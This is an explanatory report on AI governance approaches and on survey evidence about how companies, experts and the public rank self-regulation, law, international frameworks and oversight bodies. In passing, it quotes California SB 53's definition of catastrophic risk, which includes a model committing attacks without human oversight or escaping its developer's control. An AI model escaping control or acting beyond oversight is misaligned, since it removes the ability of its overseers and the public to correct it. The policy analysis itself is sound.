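# Stakeholder views on self-regulation, national law and international frameworks for AI risk

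## What approaches are being compared?

AI governance is the set of rules and institutions that companies and states use to try to limit harm from artificial intelligence. It has grown quickly since 2023. Developers have published safety policies for their models, the European Union and several American states have passed laws, and governments have signed international declarations and set up institutes to test models. Companies, officials, researchers, campaigners and the general public disagree over which of these approaches to rely on most.

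Much of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. California's 2025 frontier AI law, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained using more than 10²⁶ computing operations (official text, on GovBuddy's *SB 53* page). Only a handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, work at or near that scale.

Any of the approaches below could, for example, require developers to test new frontier models before release for dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to guide a novice through making a biological weapon or to break into computer networks unaided. The approaches differ in who writes the requirement, who looks at the results, and what happens to a developer that skips the tests.

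### Five ways to require the same test

Self-regulation consists of rules that companies write, apply and enforce themselves, alone or through an industry body. The rules often take the form of a code of conduct, a set of written commitments that an organisation adopts voluntarily and can break without legal penalty. Frontier developers' version is the frontier safety framework, a published policy stating which model capabilities trigger which safeguards. The developer decides which capabilities count as dangerous, and chooses, runs and interprets the tests. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) finds that laboratories also define the risks, select the evaluation criteria and unilaterally revise their promises under the commitments companies made at the White House in 2023 and at the Seoul AI summit in 2024.

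Under self-regulation, a company that skips its own test may lose customers or damage its reputation. *Beyond Training* (2026), a study of ways to govern AI models while they run, lists reputation, contracts and pressure between firms as the only means of enforcement. None of these applies to a company that never joined a voluntary scheme, or to someone who modifies an open-weight model (one whose parameters anyone can download).

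Under co-regulation, the state sets the duty and industry helps to write or apply the detailed rules. The European Parliament, Council and Commission's *Interinstitutional agreement on better law-making* (2003), since replaced by a later agreement, gives an early official definition. The legislature sets the objectives and entrusts recognised parties, such as companies or associations, with achieving them. Those parties may agree on practical arrangements, the Commission checks the draft against the law, and the law specifies what happens if the arrangement fails. For the testing duty, a statute would require developers to look for dangerous capabilities, and a code drafted with industry would specify how. A developer that did not follow the code would have to show the regulator that it had met the duty some other way. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI works roughly like this.

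Binding law means rules made by a state or the EU that courts or regulators can enforce with penalties. For example, Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires providers of the most powerful models to evaluate them and to document adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make a model misbehave. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, these duties have applied since 2 August 2025. A developer that skips the test now risks a penalty as well as damage to its reputation. But Article 55 calls for "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art", which legislators can rarely write themselves. This is one reason binding law so often relies on a code or a standard. A stricter statute could require a licence for release, so that the developer would have to wait for a regulator to approve the test results.

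An international framework is an agreement or process among states. It may be a treaty, such as the Council of Europe's convention on AI, which binds the states that ratify it. It may also be a declaration, which is soft law, meaning principles, guidelines and standards that are meant to guide behaviour but that no court can enforce. Diplomats write the text, and a secretariat, inspectors or the states themselves may check compliance. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) includes reciprocal verification among the things two states, such as the United States and China, might negotiate. Suppose fifty states agreed that every frontier model must undergo the test. A company would normally have no duty under the agreement until its own government wrote one into domestic law, and the agreement would not cover developers in other states. If one government let its companies skip the test,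 the others could protest, retaliate or withdraw.

An independent oversight body tests, audits, licenses or supervises AI and is separate from the developers. It may be public or private, and it usually checks AI against rules set elsewhere. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, can test for dangerous capabilities with staff whom no developer pays. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) notes that the institute's first trends report, in December 2025, brought together evaluation research on more than 30 frontier systems.

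The institute depends on developers to share their models voluntarily, and other governments can interfere. The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), citing the Telegraph, reported in October that the Trump administration had dropped a request that American developers not share new models with the institute before release. A testing body's legal powers determine what it can do when a model fails a test. A licensing authority could block the release, an auditor can report its findings, and a body with voluntary access can warn the developer and the government.

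### Combining them

SB 53 makes a voluntary practice enforceable. The California legislature found that the major developers had already made frontier frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or fully enough. The law therefore requires each large developer, meaning one with annual revenue above $500 million, to write, publish and follow a framework. It doesn't prescribe a particular test, so each company describes how it will assess dangerous capabilities. If the company doesn't do what it described, the state's Attorney General can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

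SB 53 still lets the company rewrite its framework, provided that it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days. A developer could therefore weaken its own test and stay within the law, so long as the new version still covered the required topics. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend the general design, in which companies devise the safeguards and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check the claims. Their reason is that companies hold much of the technical expertise.

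Illinois has added a requirement that, from 2028, large developers hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). According to the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026), the audit checks whether companies comply with their own standards, so a company with undemanding standards could receive a clean report. To keep the auditor independent, the version of the bill that the first chamber passed (Illinois General Assembly, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*) allows the developer to pay the auditor, but forbids either to hold a financial interest in the other and forbids any fee that depends on the result.

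Combinations can also span jurisdictions. A separate bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer with a suitable safety protocol satisfy part of the bill by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements of the EU's code.

The federal arrangement in the United States is harder to classify. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, told agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The order rules out using this framework to create mandatory licensing or preclearance. Yet it has the government develop a classified process for measuring cyber capabilities, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet the threshold. The law firm Ropes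 & Gray's briefing, *Trump’s AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), therefore treats the scheme as voluntary in form but institutionally substantial. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reported that the White House finalised the framework in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) found that it had not published the text.

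The state writes this rule and carries out the assessment, but a company can decline to take part without breaking the law. It is debatable whether this counts as independent oversight. The NSA is separate from the developers, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the agency's director both sets the standard and judges models against it, and that no outside expert is in a position to catch errors.

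Specialists classify the same arrangements differently. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* classes the British institute's voluntary testing as domestic regulation, along with the EU AI Act, and mentions third-party auditors under industry self-regulation. *Industry Self-Regulation* (2015), a review of 23 consumer-protection schemes by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy states, places co-regulation on a continuum between self-regulation and government rules. Schemes can also move along that continuum. The American toy industry wrote a safety standard in 1976, and by 2012 a version of it had become a mandatory federal rule.

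Some scholars favour combining these approaches. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (2025) draws on the "smart regulation" school, which holds that states, companies and third parties regulate best when their tools work together. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) reaches a similar view by looking at the supply chain. It argues that several partly independent centres have to watch one another because no single organisation controls all of the model, the computing power and the application.

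Ranking these approaches is complicated because a person can consistently support more than one. For example, someone might want a legislature to require testing, companies to design the tests and an outside auditor to check them. If a survey asks this person to choose between "self-regulation" and "government regulation", either answer leaves out most of what they think.

### Who holds the opinions

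Industry includes frontier laboratories, smaller developers, firms that release open-weight models, suppliers of chips and cloud computing, and the many businesses that only buy AI. Their interests differ. A large laboratory may tolerate an annual audit that a start-up could not afford, and a firm that releases its model's weights cannot monitor users the way a firm selling access can.

Governments disagree about which approach to take, both between countries and within them. Gasser (2024), in Issues in Science and Technology, placed Japan, Singapore and India among the countries that rely largely on self-regulation and standards, and Canada, Brazil and China among those that prefer law. Some of those placements are already out of date. In the United States, Illinois passed its audit law even though, according to Levi and colleagues, the Trump administration strongly opposed state laws that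 regulate AI developers.

Researchers include the computer scientists who build and test models as well as scholars of law, ethics and politics. They disagree about how likely a catastrophe is and whether it should take attention away from harms that people already suffer. Some work for AI companies. Civil society includes campaign groups, charities, unions and consumer organisations. It is similarly divided between groups that focus on catastrophe and groups that focus on civil rights, privacy or jobs. One bill can still draw on both sorts of concern. The California Legislature's analysis of SB 53 lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source.

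People move between these groups, so the groups are less distinct than they look in a survey table. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues record that one contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports under SB 53. The general public is separate from all four groups, and surveys are the main evidence of what it wants.

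### What people say and what they do

A group's stated preference is what it says it wants, while its revealed preference is what can be inferred from its lobbying, votes, signatures and compliance. The 30 days in the June order illustrate the difference. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a note by a lobbying firm, reports that a May draft allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and that some industry officials pushed for 14. A survey asking companies whether they support government testing would have missed this disagreement, because the bargaining was over how much testing there would be.

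Behaviour also needs interpreting. The officials who asked for 14 days may have wanted a weaker test, or may have thought two weeks were enough. Lobbying and signatures also show only how someone chose among the available options. The OECD found that industries have frequently started self-regulatory schemes in response to a threat of government regulation, so a company's signature on a code may show only that the company prefers the code to a law, not that it would have wanted a code without the threat. A company's compliance with a binding law is even weaker evidence of its preferences, because it may only be avoiding the fine.

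### What people mean by "AI risk"

SB 53 covers "catastrophic risk", which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user. The definition excludes unfair hiring software, even if it harms many people.

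Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* contrasts SB 53's focus on developing frontier models with Colorado's AI Act, which concerns "high-risk" systems and their downstream use. The Colorado law targets algorithmic discrimination, in which software treats people worse because of characteristics such as race or sex. The EU AI Act's term "systemic risk" covers the concerns of both laws, since it includes threats to public safety and to fundamental rights.

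These meanings of risk lead to different rankings of the approaches. Testing before release suits catastrophic risk fairly well, because a tester can check whether the model is capable of helping to make a weapon. Discrimination depends much more on what an employer or a bank does with the model after release. A respondent who has been refused a loan may care about a right of appeal and have no view on laboratory testing, while one who fears an engineered pandemic may want testing and a treaty to extend it to other countries. The type of risk can also determine which approaches are available. In 2003, the European Parliament, Council and Commission agreed not to use self-regulation or co-regulation where fundamental rights were at stake.

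Stakeholders' actions need to be interpreted with the same care. Pillsbury (2026), another law firm, notes that the developer xAI is challenging Colorado's discrimination law in court and that the US Department of Justice has intervened in the case. The lawsuit is good evidence of xAI's attitude to that law, but we can infer little from it about xAI's attitude to testing models for dangerous capabilities.

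### One instrument of each kind, as of December 2026

- Self-regulation: Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework (2025), which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites
- Co-regulation: the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (July 2025)
- Binding law: the EU AI Act (in force since August 2024)
- International framework: the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI (open for signature since September 2024)
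- Independent oversight body: the UK AI Security Institute (founded in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute)

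## How do the groups rank the approaches when asked the same questions?

Between late 2019 and mid-2024, four studies each asked companies and other groups the same questions about AI rules. In all four, most respondents outside business wanted more than self-regulation. Companies were more supportive of self-regulation, though many also supported particular legal requirements.

The earliest study is EY's *Bridging AI's trust gaps* (2020), a survey of companies and policymakers that the accounting and consulting firm ran with The Future Society, a think tank. *AI regulation in the European Union* (Tallberg, Lundgren and Geith, 2024) analyses organisations' responses to the European Commission's 2020 consultation on a white paper that set out options for what became the AI Act. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, consulted institutions in 2021 while it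 was preparing a legal framework for AI, and its secretariat summarised the replies in *Draft analysis of the Multi-Stakeholder Consultation* (2021). *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a Policy Delphi, which surveys experts in rounds to map their disagreements rather than settle them.

| Study | Answers collected | Who answered | Share from business |
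|---|---|---|---|
| EY | Late 2019 to early 2020 | 284 companies, 71 policymakers | 80% |
| Tallberg and colleagues | February to June 2020 | 505 organisations in the EU | 40% |
| Council of Europe | March to May 2021 | 260 institutions | 19% |
| Ojanen and colleagues | April to June 2024 | 29 experts over two rounds | 10% |

Only the Delphi took place after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The other three record the groups' views from a time when the typical worries were facial recognition, hiring software and predictive policing, before frontier models became a political issue. Even the Delphi answers are more than two years old, and they predate most of the EU's experience of applying the AI Act.

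### Self-regulation against government regulation

Two of the studies asked almost the same question. EY asked whether self-regulation by industry is better than government regulation of AI. Among companies, 59% agreed and 16% disagreed, while 24% of policymakers agreed and 63% disagreed. The Council of Europe asked whether self-regulation by companies is more efficient than government regulation at preventing violations of human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Only 12% agreed, and 76% disagreed.

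Much of the difference between the EY and Council results comes from who responded, so it doesn't show that opinion turned sharply against self-regulation in the year between them. If EY had pooled its 355 answers, about 52% would have agreed that self-regulation is better, because companies outnumbered policymakers four to one. If the same answers were reweighted to count both groups equally, the figure would be about 42%. If companies made up 19%, as they did in the Council's consultation, it would be about 31%. The remaining gap between 31% and the Council's 12% must have other causes. The Council's statement was narrower, most of its respondents were European, and it heard from many campaigners and academics, whom EY did not survey as separate groups.

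The Council published its results only as totals, so we can't tell how many companies were among the 31 respondents (12%) who agreed that self-regulation is more efficient. About 50 respondents came from the private sector. If all 31 were companies, about 62% of companies agreed, slightly more than in the EY survey, but if agreement was spread evenly across groups, only 12% of companies did.

The result was firmer when the Council asked whether self-regulation is *sufficient* to prevent such violations. Of the 260 respondents, 85% said no and only 16 said yes. Even if all 16 were companies, about two-thirds of the companies did not agree that self-regulation is enough. So a company may think self-regulation works better than government rules and still doubt that it can prevent violations on its own. Respondents also had no favourite form of self-regulation. When asked which instrument is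 most efficient, 32% chose ethics guidelines, 29% chose voluntary certification and 32% wanted something else.

Answers to EY's other questions suggest why companies and policymakers disagreed. Fifty-nine per cent of companies, but only 21% of policymakers, agreed that companies invest in ethical AI even when it reduces profits. About half the companies thought it impossible to regulate AI because algorithms are constantly evolving, compared with 8% of policymakers. Two-thirds of policymakers said that regulators don't understand the complexities of the technology and of business, but most policymakers still preferred government regulation. Their preference seems to rest more on distrust of companies' motives than on confidence in the state's expertise.

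The EY survey counted other experts who influence policy as "policymakers", along with legislators and regulators, and it let respondents judge for themselves whether they knew enough to take part. EY also sells assurance services, and its report recommends independent third parties to bridge the gap between companies and governments, so it had a commercial interest in finding a gap. This is a stronger reason to discount the recommendation than to discount the percentages.

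### The level of risk changes the ranking

The Council of Europe described three kinds of system and asked what should happen to each, which left respondents less to imagine than a general question about self-regulation would. It defined "risk" as the size of the harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and "probability" as the chance that the harm would occur. Respondents could pick only one option.

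| Preferred response | High risk, high probability | High risk, low probability | Low risk, high probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban | 29% | 7% | 4% |
| Moratorium | 11% | 13% | 5% |
| Binding law | 52% | 61% | 58% |
| Self-regulation | 5% | 13% | 28% |

Binding law came first in every column. Its share was lowest for the most dangerous systems, but only because 40% of respondents wanted to ban or suspend them instead. A ban or moratorium would also need legal force, so in total about 92% of respondents wanted some kind of compulsory rule for these systems, compared with about two-thirds for low-risk systems.

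The answers also show that some institutions reject self-regulation in general but accept it for low-risk systems. Seventy-four of the 260 respondents chose it as the right approach for such systems, yet all but 39 rejected the claim that self-regulation is sufficient. At least 35 institutions must therefore have given both answers. The Council did not ask about systems with low risk and low probability, where its secretariat expected more support for self-regulation.

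The questionnaire presented a fairly weak version of self-regulation, illustrated with ethics guidelines and voluntary certification. A frontier safety framework with stated thresholds and tests might have attracted more support. The questionnaire also had no questions about biological weapons or loss of control. A model that might help someone cause a pandemic would presumably belong in the middle column, but that is an extrapolation from the institutions' answers about courts, policing and discrimination.

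Respondents to the EU's consultation had similar views about low-risk systems. The European Commission's *Public consultation on the AI White Paper* (2020) found that half supported voluntary labels for systems that are not high-risk, and 34% did not. The written comments were more negative, though for conflicting reasons. Some people distrusted self-regulation, while others thought a label would cost too much or would favour the big companies that could afford it.

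The groups also disagreed about where self-regulation of low-risk systems should end and compulsory requirements should begin. Fifty-five per cent of business respondents, and 63% of large companies, wanted to limit new compulsory requirements to high-risk applications, compared with 39% of citizens. Businesses complained that the definition of "high-risk" was unclear, while academics and civil society groups often objected that two risk categories were too few. A company and a campaign group could both support "binding law for high-risk AI" and still disagree about whether it should cover a particular hiring tool.

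### Which checks should be compulsory?

The Council of Europe then asked about five ways of checking that developers and users comply. An impact assessment examines how a system is likely to affect people's rights. An "intersectional" audit looks for discrimination against people who belong to several disadvantaged groups at once. A regulatory sandbox lets companies try out a system under a regulator's supervision. The table gives the shares of all respondents who called each mechanism highly useful, who included it in their preferred combination of up to three, and who wanted it in a binding or a non-binding instrument.

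| Mechanism | Highly useful | In preferred combination | Binding | Non-binding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impact assessments | 60% | 78% | 79% | 13% |
| Audits | 57% | 67% | 69% | 18% |
| Continuous automated monitoring | 41% | 43% | 48% | 33% |
| Certification and quality labels | 40% | 49% | 48% | 33% |
| Regulatory sandboxes | 36% | 29% | 40% | 38% |

Respondents rated the five similarly for usefulness, with at least three-quarters calling each one highly or rather useful. Support for making them compulsory varied much more. Large majorities wanted compulsory impact assessments and audits, but respondents split almost evenly on sandboxes, which mainly help companies to experiment.

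Certification can belong to more than one approach. Voluntary certification was an example of self-regulation in the earlier questions, but here nearly half of respondents wanted certification to be part of a binding instrument. Some commented that competition among unregulated certifiers was lowering standards, and others said that certifying an AI system makes little sense if the system keeps changing afterwards.

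Most respondents supported independent oversight, but as an addition to law. Eighty-five per cent agreed that states should set up public oversight mechanisms for systems that may breach legal norms on human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and 82% wanted authorities always to have access to the code for external audits. Sixty-nine per cent favoured compulsory audits, but the question did not specify who would carry them out, so respondents may have had different auditors in mind.

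The European Commission's consultation came closer to asking who should check AI systems. Sixty-two per cent of respondents wanted checks both before and after a system reaches the market. Twenty-eight per cent chose external assessment of high-risk systems, and 21% chose self-assessment by the company before release. In their comments, businesses tended to prefer self-assessment, while civil society groups proposed independent bodies and worried that authorities would lack the resources to do the checks.

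The Council asked about four international activities that it might take on. Ninety per cent of respondents thought it useful to monitor AI laws in member states, 89% to run an observatory for sharing good practice, 87% to set up a centre of expertise and 80% to help states ratify and apply the Council's agreements. None of these would allow the Council to inspect a company or punish a government, so the high scores are weak evidence of support for an international body with real powers. Some respondents did ask for one in their comments, proposing special courts or arbitration centres to settle disputes about AI.

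The Council did not publish any of these answers by group either, yet it concluded that stakeholders from all sectors overwhelmingly support a binding instrument, giving a figure of 74%. That figure matches the share of respondents who said that *existing* instruments are insufficient. Someone could hold that view and want an EU regulation, or better enforcement of data protection law, instead of a new convention. The totals also don't establish agreement across sectors. Sixty-seven respondents did not call existing instruments insufficient, and only about 50 respondents were businesses, so every business could have been among the 67. The questions that offered binding rules as an option provide better evidence of support for them.

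Respondents' comments suggest that the totals conceal differences between the groups. The secretariat counted how often the word "surveillance" appeared in them and found it almost 200 times in comments from civil society, just under 20 times in those from the public sector and barely ten times in those from companies. It saw this as a sign of a wide gap between civil society's expectations of the legal framework and those of the other two groups.

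### How far apart are business and everyone else?

Tallberg and colleagues separated the groups. They began with 1,216 contributions to the European Commission's consultation and removed 460 that did not identify the respondent, 119 from outside the EU and 132 from private citizens. Of the 505 organisations left, 201 were companies or business associations.

To measure how strict a law each organisation wanted, they used six of the Commission's questions. Each one asked how important a mandatory requirement was, from 1 ("not important at all") to 5 ("very important"). The requirements concerned:

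- the quality of training data
- the keeping of records and data
- information about a system's purpose
- robustness and accuracy
- human oversight
- clear liability and safety rules

An organisation's score for "regulatory stringency" is the average of its six answers. Business scored 4.18, academic institutions 4.54 and non-governmental organisations (NGOs) 4.72. The remaining organisations, including trade unions and public authorities, scored 4.76. An organisation that answered "4" five times and "5" once would score 4.17, about the same as the average business. One that answered "4" twice and "5" four times would score 4.67, a little below the average NGO. The difference is statistically significant, but all four averages fall between "important" and "very important".

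Every group rated the requirements near the top of the scale, partly because respondents could mark all six as very important. They did not have to choose between human oversight and cheaper products, or between a legal duty and a voluntary one. It is also hard to argue in public that accuracy is unimportant. The white paper proposed these requirements only for high-risk systems, so a company could endorse them all and expect few of them to apply to its own products. An NGO that wanted to ban some uses of AI outright could not give a score above 5. The scale therefore probably understates the disagreement.

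The European Commission also asked in the same consultation whether existing legislation could deal with people's concerns about AI, and the answers support this reading. Fifty-six per cent of citizens and 46% of civil society respondents saw a need for new legislation, but only 19% of business respondents did. The most common business answer, at 42%, was that current legislation may have some gaps. These figures cover a wider set of respondents than the 505 organisations, so the comparison is rough. Still, many businesses appear to have rated mandatory requirements as important without wanting a new law to impose them. They may have preferred to amend existing rules on products and data, or they may have meant only that the six topics matter.

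The "business" category combines smaller and large companies, which answered differently. Forty-one per cent of small and medium-sized companies saw a need for new legislation, against 11% of large ones. Sixty-two per cent of the smaller companies wanted to revise the EU's directive on defective products to cover AI, against 32% of the large ones. On both questions, the smaller companies were closer to civil society than to large companies. The Commission did not explain the difference between smaller and large companies. One possibility is that smaller firms more often buy AI than build it, and want a clear claim against the supplier when it goes wrong.

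Technology companies were somewhat less worried about AI than other businesses, though the evidence for this is weak. They scored 4.06 on stringency and other businesses scored 4.22, a difference that could be due to chance. Tallberg and colleagues suggest that technology companies may want predictable rules even when they see less danger. The sample included only about 50 technology companies, so a real difference could also have gone undetected.

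The divide between businesses and other organisations was wider in countries with a stronger AI industry. The researchers measured that strength with an index based on factors such as AI companies per head and start-up funding. As the index rose from its lowest value to its highest, the predicted stringency score for a business fell from about 4.4 to 4.1. In countries at the bottom of the index, the two groups gave fairly similar answers.

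Tallberg and colleagues predicted this pattern and give a reason for each side. Companies in a strong AI sector are better placed to profit from an open European market, so strict rules would cost them more. NGOs, unions and researchers in the same countries are more likely to have already experienced the technology's problems. Both explanations are plausible, but the study shows only that the opinions and the index are correlated. Researchers would need to survey the same countries over several years to see whether a growing industry widens the disagreement between the groups.

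### Who takes the trouble to answer

None of the four studies drew a random sample. Respondents to the two consultations chose to take part, and doing so gave them a chance to influence a law in preparation. This could distort the results in either direction, since organisations that wanted a law and those that feared one both had a reason to respond.

Tallberg and colleagues are cautious about applying their results to organisations that did not take part, because nobody has a list of all the organisations with a stake in AI policy and so nobody can calculate how far the respondents differ from the whole group. Earlier research on bias in EU consultations is also divided. Some scholars concluded that the Commission had managed to reduce it, while others found that business was over-represented, especially on technical subjects that attract little public attention.

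Organisations can also express their views in other ways. A multinational with an office in Brussels can speak to officials directly, whereas a small charity may depend on the online form. In June 2023, after the European Parliament had adopted its position on the AI Act, about 150 business executives published an open letter calling for laxer rules. The letter would be unexpected from the average business score of 4.18 alone, but it addressed a different matter, an actual text with actual costs.

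Consultations also give an association that represents thousands of companies the same weight as a research institute with a dozen staff, so their percentages describe only the respondents, not any wider population. Ninety per cent of the institutions that answered the Council of Europe were based in Europe, and 84% of contributions to the EU's consultation came from member states. American and Chinese developers, who build most frontier models, are barely represented in either.

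For these reasons, the order of the groups is more reliable than the exact percentages. Business was the group least in favour of binding rules in both the EY survey and the EU's consultation, although the two recruited people differently and asked different questions. Self-selection could explain this result only if companies sceptical of binding rules, or campaigners and officials enthusiastic about them, were more likely to respond both times.

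### What experts want and what they expect

The Delphi study is more recent but much smaller. Ojanen and colleagues invited 203 experts on European AI policy, and 22 completed the first round. The second round had 19 participants, including 12 returning from the first. Nearly all of the panel were academics, EU policymakers, or staff of think tanks and NGOs. Two participants in the first round and one in the second came from industry.

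In the second round, 80% disagreed that the EU should continue to rely on industry self-regulation and 10% agreed. These percentages fit 20 answers, although the authors count 19 participants. One panellist from an NGO or think tank argued that competition makes self-regulation unsuitable, and complained that developers in the UK had not provided the early access for testing that they had promised. Only one respondent came from industry, so the result doesn't show what companies thought. The authors warn that the make-up of the panel may have led to more faith in formal regulation.

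The wording also matters because the statement described self-regulation of general-purpose AI "through standardization, conformity assessments and code of practices", which are closer to co-regulation under the AI Act. Some experts may have rejected the statement because they opposed industry's influence over the details of the law, and others because they opposed leaving companies to police themselves. They did not reject standards altogether, since 55% in the same round rated standard-setting with industry as important for keeping the EU's rules up to date. 84% said the same of giving the EU's AI Office and national authorities enough resources to enforce the rules.

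For some proposals, the Delphi asked separately how desirable and how likely each one was. In the first round, 86% of the panel found it desirable for treaties or international bodies to provide robust global governance of AI by the end of the decade, and 28% thought it likely. The panel was more divided on severe restrictions on ever larger models on safety grounds, which 48% found desirable and only 9% expected within a few years. New forms of citizen participation in the EU averaged 4.1 out of 5 for desirability and 2.8 for likelihood.

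Ojanen and colleagues attribute this "desirability-probability gap" largely to the speed of AI development and the belief that countries are in a race. Eighty-one per cent of the panel thought AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. Expectations of global governance may also have fallen since the EY survey, in which two-thirds of policymakers predicted that an intergovernmental organisation would lead the governance of AI. But EY surveyed different people, and asked them who was most likely to lead, not whether the resulting governance would be robust.

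Support for global governance in principle also did not lead to agreement on where it should happen. When the second-round panel rated possible forums, cooperation on technical standards averaged 3.6 out of 5, as did international agreements such as those of the Council of Europe and the OECD. A new scientific body and the network of AI safety institutes both averaged 3.4. Broad cooperation through the United Nations came last, at 2.8.

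Ranking the approaches is complicated because most surveys don't specify whether respondents should judge how desirable each approach is or how likely it is to happen. An expert who would ideally like a treaty, but thinks one is unlikely, might rank national law first in a survey about what governments should do next.

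## What does the public prefer, and does the form of the question matter?

Surveys of the general public use samples meant to resemble the population, unlike the consultations in the previous section. These surveys show broad support for regulating AI, but they provide much less evidence about which approach people would put first. The answers depend heavily on whether respondents can approve of several regulators or have to choose between them.

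### Approving several regulators at once

The largest of these surveys is a joint project of the University of Melbourne and the accounting and consulting firm KPMG, which helped pay for it. Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025), in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*, surveyed 48,340 adults in 47 countries between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They asked how far people agreed that each of five regulators should regulate AI.

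| Proposed regulator | Agree | Neutral | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| International law and regulation | 76% | 15% | 9% |
| Co-regulation by industry, government and regulators | 71% | 17% | 12% |
| The government or existing regulators | 69% | 17% | 14% |
| Industry that uses or develops AI | 65% | 17% | 18% |
| A dedicated, independent AI regulator | 64% | 21% | 15% |

The "agree" column adds up to 345%, so the average respondent endorsed about three and a half of the five. At least 41% must have endorsed both international law (76%) and regulation by industry (65%). These figures therefore don't show how many people would choose a treaty over a national law, or how many would be content with self-regulation alone.

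Some people may also agree with most statements in a survey. Seventy per cent of respondents said that AI needs regulation, but 76% said that international law should regulate it. The difference was larger in India, where 48% saw a need for regulation but at least 60% endorsed international regulation. Those answers are consistent if people meant that any regulation should be international, but they could also reflect a habit of agreeing.

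The dedicated regulator came last mainly because more people were neutral about it, though industry attracted more disagreement. Assurance by an independent third party also came last when Gillespie and colleagues asked what would make people more willing to trust an AI system. Seventy-four per cent chose it, compared with 82% to 86% for the other seven safeguards, which included laws, human intervention and a right to opt out. Most people support independent oversight, but it seems to be less familiar or less persuasive than the alternatives.

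### Making people choose

Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, required respondents to choose between options. They surveyed 14,239 adults in December 2025 in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the UK and the US. The Melbourne study also covered all seven countries, and both teams recruited respondents through Dynata, which makes the two surveys easier to compare.

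Their method was a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between packages whose features vary at random. Each package was a proposal for regulating AI, with three features:

- its purpose, either strengthening "people's safety against AI harms" or strengthening technological innovation
- who would develop the rules, either government authorities or technology firms
- the level at which the rules would apply, either national or international

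Two versions of three features make eight possible proposals. The experiment then worked as follows:

1. The respondent read a short text about the benefits and risks of AI in the workplace, policing or warfare.
2. The survey software put together two proposals at random and showed them side by side.
3. The respondent chose one, then rated each from 1 ("strongly oppose") to 7 ("strongly support").
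4. The respondent did this three times for each of the three areas, making nine choices in all.
5. The researchers took every proposal with a given feature, such as rules developed by government, and calculated how often people had chosen it. They call this share the marginal mean.

A marginal mean of 50% indicates that the feature made no difference. The software varied the other features at random, so proposals from governments were as likely as those from firms to aim at safety or to be international. Any gap between their marginal means beyond sampling error must therefore come from who develops the rules.

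Respondents preferred safety to innovation by 12.5 percentage points. They preferred government authorities to technology firms, and international rules to national ones, by 2.9 points each. The order is the same as in the Melbourne survey, with international regulation ahead of national government and government ahead of industry, but the two smaller gaps are only about a quarter the size of the safety gap.

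Because the ratings come from the same people, they show how much the format matters. The least popular combination (national rules developed by firms to promote innovation) averaged about 4.5 out of 7, above the midpoint of 4. The most popular (international rules developed by governments to protect safety) averaged about 4.8. So respondents tended to approve of every kind of regulation when they rated the proposals separately, as in the Melbourne survey. Institutions had similarly approved of all five compliance checks in the Council of Europe's consultation.

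A proposal's purpose mattered more than its author and level combined. Lundgren and Tallberg's estimates imply that people would choose national safety rules developed by firms about 53% of the time, and international innovation rules developed by governments about 47% of the time. This result is somewhat encouraging for supporters of self-regulation, but respondents could take the stated purpose for granted. In practice, people who distrust companies may doubt that company-written rules would make anyone safer.

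The experiment also left out several approaches that governments use. Respondents could not choose co-regulation or an independent oversight body, and the features did not specify whether the national or international rules would be binding.

### How large is a three-point gap?

Suppose that proposals from governments have a marginal mean of 51.5% and proposals from firms 48.5%. The share of people who would choose the government's rules over the firms' rules is slightly higher than 51.5%, because the marginal mean also includes pairs in which both proposals came from the same kind of author.

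The software never showed two identical proposals together, but the two could share one or two features. Each proposal could appear beside seven others, three of which had the same author as it did, so the two proposals shared an author in 3/7 of pairs (about 43%).

When both proposals came from governments, the respondent had to choose one and reject the other, so governments' proposals won exactly 50% of the time. If *p* is the percentage who chose the government's proposal when the authors differed, then:

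51.5 = (3/7 × 50) + (4/7 × *p*)

This gives *p* = 52.6, meaning that people would pick a government's rules over firms' rules in about 526 of 1,000 choices. The same calculation converts the 12.5-point gap for safety into a split of about 61% to 39%.

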